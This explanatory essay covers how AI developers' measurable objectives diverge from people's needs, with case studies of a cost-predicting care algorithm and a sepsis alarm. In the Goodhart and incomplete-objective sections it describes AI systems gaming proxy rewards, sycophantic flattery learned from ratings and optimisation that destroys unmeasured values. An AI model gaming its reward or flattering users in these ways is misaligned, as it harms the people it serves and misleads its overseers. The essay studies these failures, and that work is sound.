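# When AI systems are built for the wrong target: gaps between developers' objectives and users' needs

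## How a user's need becomes a number that a system optimises

Developers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do well on something they can specify and measure. A hospital model predicts a value from patients' records, a social media feed ranks posts by the chance of a click, and a coding assistant writes programs that must pass a set of tests. People's needs are usually harder to specify. When the measurable target differs from the need, a system can harm people while doing exactly what its developer built it to do. For example, one care programme picked patients by their expected medical costs, although it was meant to help the sickest.

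A need is what a person would be better off getting from a system, whether they use it or somebody else uses it on them. An objective is the quantity that a developer sets the system to maximise or predict. Needs differ from wishes, because people may enjoy a chatbot's sycophancy (its tendency to agree with or flatter them at the expense of truth or their interests) and still be worse off for it.

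No program can compute a need, so developers replace it, in steps, with an objective that a program can compute. Someone states a goal and picks a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. The developers then collect values of the proxy, train a model on them, and test and release the model.

### From a need to a label

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, draw on six months of fieldwork in the data science team of an American e-commerce company. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with low credit scores or short credit histories who wanted a car loan. Those people presumably needed a loan they could afford. CarCorp's stated goal was to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

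Databases don't record quality directly, so the staff first defined it as "financeability", or whether a dealer could finance the person. Dealers differ in whom they approve, so the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to agree. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, which left the data scientists with too little data to learn from. They used credit scores instead, which CarCorp had for about 10 per cent of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the staff redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The score was now a proxy for the dealer's decision, which was a proxy for financeability, which was in turn a proxy for quality. Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, where the models sorted them little better than chance, and the project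 ended at this stage.

Problem formulation is the work of turning a goal into a question that a model can answer by predicting a variable. Passi and Barocas describe it as more a negotiation than a translation, and the outcome affects people who have no part in it. Matching applicants with dealers would have given most applicants a chance with some dealer. The credit-score version would have excluded everyone with a score below 500, even if dealers had financed such people before. Which version was fairer is not obvious, since matching would also have copied whatever biases the dealers already had. The staff chose on the basis of cost and the available data, and did not debate the question in terms of fairness.

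Interviews suggest that this way of working is common. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education, a small sample drawn from the researchers' own professional networks. The interviewees were flexible about validity (whether a variable captured what they meant to measure), but several were rigid about predictive performance. One used a cut-off of 0.7 in AUROC to decide whether to go ahead with a project. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Another, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Kidney function was so close by definition to some of the model's inputs that it was unclear whether the model had found any real signal,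 though this person would have been stricter about a tool for the clinic. When validity and predictive performance conflict, it is easier to compromise on validity because it can't be reduced to a single score.

### From a label to real use

Once developers have a proxy, they record its value for each example as a label, which the model learns to predict. Systems that generate text or actions often learn instead from a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely than others. Users' ratings served as one such signal in the training of a ChatGPT update in April 2025. In both cases, training fits the model to the labels or scores, whether or not they capture what the developers intended.

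*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits the work into a measurement step, in which developers construct a stand-in for the outcome they care about, and a prediction step, in which they train a model to predict the stand-in. Developers can use data held back from training to check how well the model predicts the stand-in, but not how well the stand-in matches the outcome, because nobody has observed the outcome itself.

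They call a systematic difference between the outcome people care about and its recorded stand-in target variable bias, and they trace it to five sources. Bail decisions illustrate four of them. A court wants to know who would commit another crime if released, but the records show only whom the police arrested again (outcome measurement error). The records also can't show what defendants who stayed in jail would have done (selective labels). Past judges chose whom to release partly by characteristics in the data, so the released defendants are not a random sample (selection bias), and partly by factors missing from the data that also affect reoffending (confounding). The fifth source, intervention effects, is easier to see in a school. If the pupils at greatest risk of failing get tutoring and then pass, a model trained on their results will rate similar pupils as low-risk.

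A label can mislead even if every entry is correct. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a case from 1995, in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and others worked on models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was death, and there is no reason to think anybody miscounted the deaths. A neural network predicted them with an AUROC of 0.86. But a simpler program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was true in the data because physicians often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. The physicians wanted to know who would die if everybody received the same treatment, but the labels recorded who died under the treatment each patient actually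 got. A hospital that followed the model would have given asthmatic patients the lowest priority for admission.

Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between how decision makers define the target and how the labels represent it. Death was the right kind of quantity to measure, but it was observed under the wrong conditions, so choosing a better label would not fully solve the problem.

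Tests before release often have the same faults. Developers compare models on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) or run an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Passi and Barocas point out that if the test labels come from the same process as the training labels, errors common to both do not show up in the score. An A/B test that measures engagement (observed use, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits) cannot show whether the extra use helped anyone.

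Real use then brings in people and habits that the test left out. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* had a model that predicted coeliac disease test results with good accuracy. But only patients who already looked ill to a physician had taken the test, and the clinic meant to run the model on everybody. Although the accuracy figures did not reveal this flaw, the data scientist noticed it, found no way round it and dropped the project. Staff can also use a sound prediction badly. Suresh and Guttag (2019) call this deployment bias in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, and give the example of a judge who reads a risk score in a way its designers did not expect. To find such problems, a developer needs post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence about a product after its release.

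### Buyers, operators, users and people affected

The word "user" can cover several people. A buyer pays for the system, an operator runs it and chooses its settings, a user reads its output or talks to it, and an affected person lives with the resulting decision. When a hospital installs a risk score, these may be the management, the IT department, a nurse and a patient. The management may want shorter stays and the nurse may want fewer false alarms, while the patient needs somebody to notice a problem in time.

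CarCorp's dealers were both its buyers and its users. The borrowers paid CarCorp nothing, and their interests counted in the project only so far as a dealer might lend to them. The developer of an essay-scoring tool for schools described a milder conflict to Guerdan and colleagues. The developer had adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in the field, but the model that did best on it never gave the top mark of six. A school that wanted dependable marks might have been content with that model, but some pupils wrote 30, 40 or even 60 attempts trying for a perfect score. The developer switched to a measure that left pupils some chance of a six.

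### Three causes of a gap, and two other kinds of failure

Developers sometimes choose the wrong quantity for a model to predict. This causes a systematic error called label choice bias, which remains even if the model predicts that quantity accurately. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn that a health model can have the wrong target even if it is accurate, reproducible and formally fair.

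In other cases, developers choose the right quantity but measure it badly. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues. One finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a hiring model that seldom picks women. Adding more examples of women doesn't help, because the model learns from human ratings of candidates and those ratings are skewed. Suresh and Guttag use the term "measurement bias" for both badly chosen and badly recorded proxies, and so does *ECHO* (2025), a newer framework for anticipating harm. The two problems are hard to separate in practice, but they need different repairs, because better records can improve a bad measurement while a wrong quantity needs a new label.

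When a gap comes from the developer's own interest, better data will not close it. A company that makes its money from advertising earns more when people stay longer, whether or not they benefit. Lawyers and economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose incentives differ and whom the principal can only partly control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the idea to AI systems that act for people, but it applies at least as well to the companies that build those systems.

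Some systems fail because they lack capability. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with Michigan's MIDAS program, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. Detecting fraud was a reasonable objective, but the program did it badly. Raji and colleagues object that worries about wrong objectives assume the industry can get its systems to carry out any clear objective. The strongest models have become far more capable since 2022, so the objection applies less to them and the choice of objective matters more. Deliberate misuse is a separate problem, because a chatbot that writes a convincing letter for a fraudster is working properly and meeting its user's need.

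In their 2023 framework, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that helps to distinguish prediction errors from a badly chosen label. The test is to imagine that the model predicts its label perfectly and consider what would still be wrong. MIDAS would have cleared the people it wrongly accused if it had detected fraud perfectly, but a model that predicts medical costs would still pass over sick people whose care costs little, however accurate its forecasts.

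### Goodhart's law in five reply styles

Suppose a company runs a help chatbot and can give it any of five reply styles. The company sees users' ratings but not whether users solved their problems. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Style | Average rating | Problems solved | Average solved by this style and all higher-rated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 40% |
| B | 2 | 30% | 47.5% |
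| C | 3 | 50% | 53.3% |
| D | 4 | 70% | 55% |
| E | 5 | 40% | 40% |

Ratings look like a decent proxy because their correlation with problems solved is 100 / √(10 × 2,000), or 0.71. Here 100 is the sum of the products of the two columns' deviations from their means, and 10 and 2,000 are the sums of the squared deviations. So the company picks style E, which solves 40 per cent of problems, when style D would have solved 70 per cent. A style drawn at random would also have solved 40 per cent on average, so choosing by ratings gained the users nothing.

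The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The table's last column shows the effect of this pressure. It follows the set-up in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), where a decision maker accepts only options that score above some threshold. As the rating threshold rises from 1 to 4, the average share of problems solved climbs from 40 to 55 per cent, but at 5 it drops back to 40.

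Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and any of them could lie behind style E:

- Regressional: a rating is partly helpfulness and partly noise, so the top-rated style has probably also been lucky. No inexact measure escapes this, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form to handle, since a statistician can discount high scores in advance.
- Extremal: the relation holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. From A to D each extra rating point goes with 20 more percentage points of problems solved. A company that had tested only those four would have forecast 90 per cent for E.
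- Causal: something raises ratings without helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the case of answer length, which may go with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: somebody with other goals games the measure, for instance a contractor whose pay depends on ratings and who has the chatbot plead for five stars.

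The extent of the damage depends on the errors at the extremes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, selecting harder for high scores still brings benefits, but smaller ones. If very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result. The company cannot tell which case it is in from a correlation of 0.71 across everyday replies.

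### When the objective leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system can keep optimising indefinitely. It describes the world by L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another, and no attribute can fall below a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a "robot" (any AI system) and can include only some of the attributes (J of the L) in its objective. The robot raises that objective step by step towards the highest value it can reach and ignores everything else.

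If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor, because as long as one is above its floor, the robot can give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. The floor may be tolerable. But the main theorem shows that for every incomplete objective and every level of well-being, however low, optimisation ends below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and one other condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that any change to the world, pushed far enough, must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute are a typical reason for this. Without this condition, the result is not guaranteed.

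"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Because well-being is extremely hard to measure, the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (values added here for illustration), for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. The system continues past this point because its objective counts only those two attributes. It stops when they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which leaves a total of about 14.1, lower than at the start.

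One of the three remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive is to forbid the robot to change anything the objective omits. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the robot may be unable to make one. If the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for example, its resources are already spent, so the robot can do nothing.

Another option is to let the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and either send a new objective or switch the robot off. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe move is to switch it off immediately. If it is efficient, and sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as doing so benefits the named ones, the person can name the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. Improvement is then certain as long as the world changes slowly between checks. In the feed example, these attributes are the scarce ones, revenue and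 engagement quality, and the person switches the robot off when all four attributes reach 5.

Combining the two works even better. The person names only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, the robot adjusts those two while holding the rest fixed, and they repeat the process. Revenue and diversity move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, then engagement quality and well-being do the same. If returns diminish, this procedure always converges on the best attainable state.

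Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related result for fixed objectives that score outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe where random or simple behaviour would have been safe, but limiting its capability by the right amount yields valuable results. They also observe that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that developers could typically fix them by changing the objective.

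Real products depart from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions in both directions. No company optimises one fixed objective for ever, so the worst outcome is not inevitable. The remedies, however, lean on conditions that are harder to meet:

- There is one person with one set of values. The "principal" may be the user, the designer or the company, and the paper leaves conflicts among several people, and the limits of human rationality, to later work. A company that updates the objective may be serving its own needs.
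- That person sees the whole state of the world and knows what each attribute is worth at the margin. Developers omit attributes largely because they cannot measure them.
- The robot reads the named attributes correctly. Ratings and clicks are themselves proxies, as style E showed.
- The robot can hold everything else still, though nobody has a full list of what "everything else" contains.
- The world changes slowly compared with the checks. A product with millions of users can change a great deal between two reviews.

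## A care programme that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Patients in these programmes get extra attention from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments, which are meant to prevent emergencies. Nurses and appointments are scarce, so the health systems rely on commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

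Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Outsiders can usually see only a commercial program's output. These researchers, working with a large academic hospital, also had the program's inputs, its objective and the patients' later health records, so they could look for the cause of its errors. Their paper did not name the product, but Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* (2019) identified the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

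### From insurance claims to a place in the programme

The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. It did not use race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the health system treated that prediction as a score for health needs.

The system automatically put forward for enrolment anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor information from their records and claims, and prompted the doctor to consider enrolling them.

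Ideally, a health system would pick the patients who would benefit most from the programme. This is a causal question, because it depends on how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Developers usually avoid it by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict need, and they use cost as a proxy for that.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

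Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using records from 2013 to 2015. All of them had insurance. The main test was calibration. A score R is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

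The algorithm failed when judged on health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. Based on earlier clinical studies, the difference in blood sugar control alone would imply a 30 per cent difference in the risk of death.

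The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery in hospital and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

Somebody who checked only average scores might have concluded that the program slightly favoured Black patients, because their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients. Black patients' care also cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540). But they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

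Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of reason why Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, but their data can't separate the two. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, even if they have insurance. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or distrust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, more of them took up recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

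The lower spending was real, whatever its causes, so a more accurate cost forecast would not have removed the bias. This was label choice bias, which comes from choosing the wrong outcome to predict, in this case cost instead of illness.

To show how the gap affected enrolment, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the 97th percentile, the cutoff for being put forward automatically, with sicker Black patients below it. For example, if a White patient just above the cutoff had two chronic conditions and a Black patient just below it had five (invented figures), the Black patient would take the place. The swaps continued until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The swaps were based on how sick patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance, so the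 46.5 per cent figure is a measure of the gap, not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

### Three labels for the same patients

A fairer test of what a developer could have done is to train new models on different labels. Obermeyer and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They split their data at random, using two thirds for training and keeping one third for testing.
2. They trained three models in the same way, all without race as an input. One predicted total cost in the coming year, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up.
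3. They took the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.
4. They measured how much of all the cost and illness in the test data those patients accounted for, and how many of them were Black.

| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
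| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, though the largest gap in any of the three performance columns is only 4.4 percentage points. But the Black share almost doubles from the top row to the bottom. A developer who compared these models only on accuracy would have seen little difference between them, and could have chosen total cost without noticing how that choice affected Black patients.

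### How much the doctors corrected

In response to the study, UnitedHealth welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare. The company said the score was only one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one hospital had used it. Burghard also called the product a rules-based system rather than AI, although the wrong target would do the same damage in either kind of system.

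The hospital's records allow a partial answer. About 1.3 per cent of the sample joined the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this group with groups of the same size chosen by four other rules.

| How patients got a place | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
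| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The enrolled patients were no sicker than a random draw from people with similar scores, which suggests that doctors were not good at spotting sick patients whom the score underrated. The Black share of enrolled patients was 0.9 percentage points higher than in such a draw, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model trained on health would have raised it by 8.6 points using the same score bands.

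This is evidence against the idea that a doctor's review makes the choice of label unimportant. It doesn't prove that the doctors judged badly, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home, whether their insurance had been continuous, and human factors that the data did not record.

### The manufacturer's fix

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

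Together they then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept everything else the same, including the patients, the inputs and the training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. It is weaker evidence that patients would benefit, because a model trained partly on health ought to do better on a measure of health, and nobody had yet enrolled patients by the new scores to see whether they fared better. Obermeyer and colleagues described an unpaid collaboration to build the improvements into a future version of the product. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the program or produce evidence against the study.

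### Was cost a reasonable label?

Predicting cost is a defensible choice. The programme is partly meant to save money, and patients with high future costs may offer the most room for savings. Spending also combines many kinds of illness into one number. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), that cost is an efficient summary of health needs, available in many data sets and usable without cleaning. The approach was standard across the field. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used programs by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools.

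The case for predicting total cost is weaker because the programme can reduce only some costs. Care management works mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A buyer interested only in savings should therefore focus on avoidable costs. In the retraining experiment, the group picked by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7 per cent of those costs, compared with 21.5 per cent for the model trained on avoidable costs and 18.2 per cent for the model trained on chronic conditions. Avoidable cost was therefore a better label than total cost for saving money, and switching from total cost to illness would have reduced the share of avoidable costs covered by only half a percentage point.

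Illness is hard to measure too. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so a count of recorded conditions can carry some of the same bias as spending. The blood tests help because they show how severe a disease is, not just whether it was recorded, but they cover only people who were tested.

Cost labels still seem to be common. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, write that developers often design these tools to predict spending. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, report that programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital and emergency use. Neither paper gives a count of programmes that predict cost alone, and some programmes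 have moved to scores that mix cost with other measures. *Pharmacoinformatics-enabled Interventions Improved Care Coordination and Identified Pharmacy-Related Safety Issues* (2024) describes a programme for older Americans whose score combines seven models of clinical and economic burden, covering risks such as falls and avoidable emergency visits.

### Checking labels and inputs before release

A developer who doubts a label can compare it with others before building the full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, to estimate how many examples a model would need to learn what a group of patients looks like. If the estimates for high-risk Black and high-risk White patients are very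 different, the label is probably picking out different kinds of people in the two groups.

They tried it on 1,024 patients from the health cost data, half Black and half White. With total cost as the label, high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Low-risk Black and White patients differed somewhat under all three labels, but least under chronic conditions.

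A small sample was enough to flag both cost labels before anyone trained a full model. But the researchers already knew the answer in this case, and the method can only rank labels that somebody has thought of and collected. It also tests only whether two groups resemble each other, so a label that picked equally healthy people from both would pass even if none of them needed help.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when a developer has no data on health and must predict cost instead, giving the model less information can help. For example, if two patients have the same illnesses but one spent more last year because they live near a good hospital, that patient will probably spend more next year too. A cost model that includes past spending therefore ranks them higher, although they are no sicker.

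The mathematics is short. Let X be a patient's current health and Y their future need, and let d be the amount by which past spending shifts the model's prediction. If cost and need are on a common scale, then adding past spending to the model changes its mean squared error, as a predictor of need, by

E[d²] − 2 E[Cov(d, Y | X)]

The first term is positive whenever past spending changes any predictions. The second term lowers the total only if, among patients with the same current health, those whose predictions go up have greater needs. If the changes in prediction are unrelated to need, or are upward for patients with less need, the model gets worse at predicting need while it gets better at predicting cost.

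Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on an artificial copy of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the original to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. But a developer with only the cost label can't run this check and has to judge which inputs reflect access to care more than illness.

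### Predicting illness or predicting benefit

All these repairs still assume that the sickest patients gain most from extra care, which there is reason to doubt. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who will have large bills but would gain little from a care coordinator. Somebody who has just started insulin, or whose insurer has refused to pay for a prescription, may be less ill but gain much more. Randomised trials of care management have also produced mixed results. Some found large reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays, while a well-known trial of the Camden Coalition's programme found none.

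The alternative is to predict the difference the programme would make. To use invented figures, suppose it would lower one patient's chance of an emergency visit from 80 to 78 per cent, and another's from 40 to 25 per cent. Ranking by risk puts the first patient ahead, while ranking by benefit puts the second ahead, because that patient's risk would fall by 15 points instead of 2. Ranking by benefit is closer to what patients need, but benefit is harder to learn to predict, because each patient either gets the help or doesn't, and nobody observes both outcomes.

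Sheth and colleagues compared the two rankings among 9,266 adult Medicaid patients in Washington State who were in the top 30 per cent for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. From May to August 2024, every clinic ranked its patients by that risk. In September, one group of clinics, with 4,694 patients, switched to ranking by predicted benefit, while the others, with 4,572, kept ranking by risk. The benefit model had learned from earlier patients by comparing changes in hospital use between those who had taken part in the programme and those who hadn't. Staff received a ranked list each month and did not know which method had produced it.

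Only 20.4 per cent of patients overlapped in the top thirds of the benefit and risk rankings. Ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses and more trouble with insurance or medication, whereas ranking by risk favoured those with several chronic conditions and a history of hospital use.

The study then compared the change in acute visits (emergency visits and hospital stays) between the two groups of clinics. Patients in the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected without the switch, a drop of almost half. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is 72 to 113 visits.

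That is a remarkably large effect for reordering a list, and there are several reasons for caution:

- Nobody assigned the clinics at random. Managers chose them partly for their readiness and for having enough past data, so the clinics that switched may have been improving anyway. By the study's own estimate, a hidden factor would need only a 1.5-fold association with both the switch and the visits to explain the result away.
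- Staff managed to engage only 2,845 of the patients, about 31 per cent. Among those, the reduction was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months. Spread over all 9,266 patients, this comes to about 64, well short of 92.4. The margins of error are wide enough to cover the difference, but it leaves room for some other cause.
- Every author except one worked for Waymark, the company that ran the programme, and held stock options in it. Waymark's income comes from a share of what health plans save when emergency visits and hospital stays fall.

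In the study's favour, the two groups had nearly identical rates of acute visits before the switch, and lower-risk patients whom the programme did not contact showed no such drop. A trial that randomly assigned clinics would settle much of the doubt.

The comparison also doesn't show whether benefit is a better target than illness, because its risk model predicted hospital use instead. The benefit model used a proxy too. Its measure of benefit was a reduction in acute visits, which is also what Waymark gets paid for. A patient who has been avoiding hospital for lack of money or trust might need to go more often, but under this measure the extra visits would count as a failure.

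### Learning from patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

In medical imaging, the usual label is a specialist's opinion. A developer collects X-rays with the radiologists' readings and trains a network to match those readings. If the radiologists overlook something, the network will learn to overlook it too.

In *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, Obermeyer describes a study of knee arthritis, published in 2021 with Emma Pierson and three others. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Doctors could attribute the extra pain to something outside the knee, perhaps stress. The usual grading scale might also miss some causes of knee pain, since it dates from 1957 and its original studies were of coal miners in Lancashire, England.

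The team therefore trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They used data from 4,172 people with knee arthritis or at high risk of it, and set aside 1,295 of them for testing. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the network's score. At least some of the unexplained pain seemed to have a cause visible in the knee.

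This could affect treatment, since patients with worse grades are more likely to get a new knee. If surgery required both severe pain and severe arthritis, 11 per cent of Black patients' knees would have qualified by the radiologists' grade and 22 per cent by the network's score, although both methods rated the same total number of knees as severe. The study did not follow anyone through surgery, so it can't show that the additional patients would have benefited.

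The patients in the training data mattered as well as the label. A network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap in pain 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size reduced it 4.9 times as much on average.

Pain scores are noisy, and the network explained only 16 per cent of their variation, against 10 per cent for the standard grade. It may also have picked up patterns that have nothing to do with knees. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on X-rays from the same national collection that could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that such networks use traces of the clinic or the X-ray machine, and that they tend to learn another shortcut when one is blocked. The pain researchers checked for this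 problem and found that their network still predicted pain among patients of the same race and income, and that its success did not depend on any single clinic, but they could not work out which features of the knee it was using.

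## A hospital alarm trained on sepsis that doctors had already noticed

The cost label in the care programme recorded how much care patients received, not how ill they were. A widely used hospital sepsis alarm had a related flaw. Its label marked when staff responded to the illness, but hospitals needed a warning before then.

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs stop working properly. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay to a 4 per cent rise in deaths. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* says survival falls by up to 8 per cent an hour. The early signs, such as fever and a fast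 heart rate, are common in other illnesses. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*.

An alarm helps patients with sepsis if it goes off before anyone suspects they have it. Once a doctor has ordered tests and antibiotics, staff learn little from the alarm. False alarms take time away from other patients and can lead to needless antibiotics.

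### A label built from bills and doctors' orders

Epic Systems sells the software that holds the medical records of about half of American patients. The first version of its Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, a formula that weights items in a patient's record and adds them into a risk score. Epic built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model updated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

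According to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic labeled a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Billing habits differ between hospitals and departments, so billing codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. The onset time depended on clinicians noticing the illness. By the Oracle Test, even a perfect version of this model would have found only the cases that doctors found anyway.

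Epic also used antibiotics as an input. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, warn of "label leakage", in which a model picks up signs that clinicians have already recognised the illness. With invented times, it could work like this:

1. At 9:00 a patient develops a fever. Many patients have fevers, so the score stays low.
2. At 11:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood.
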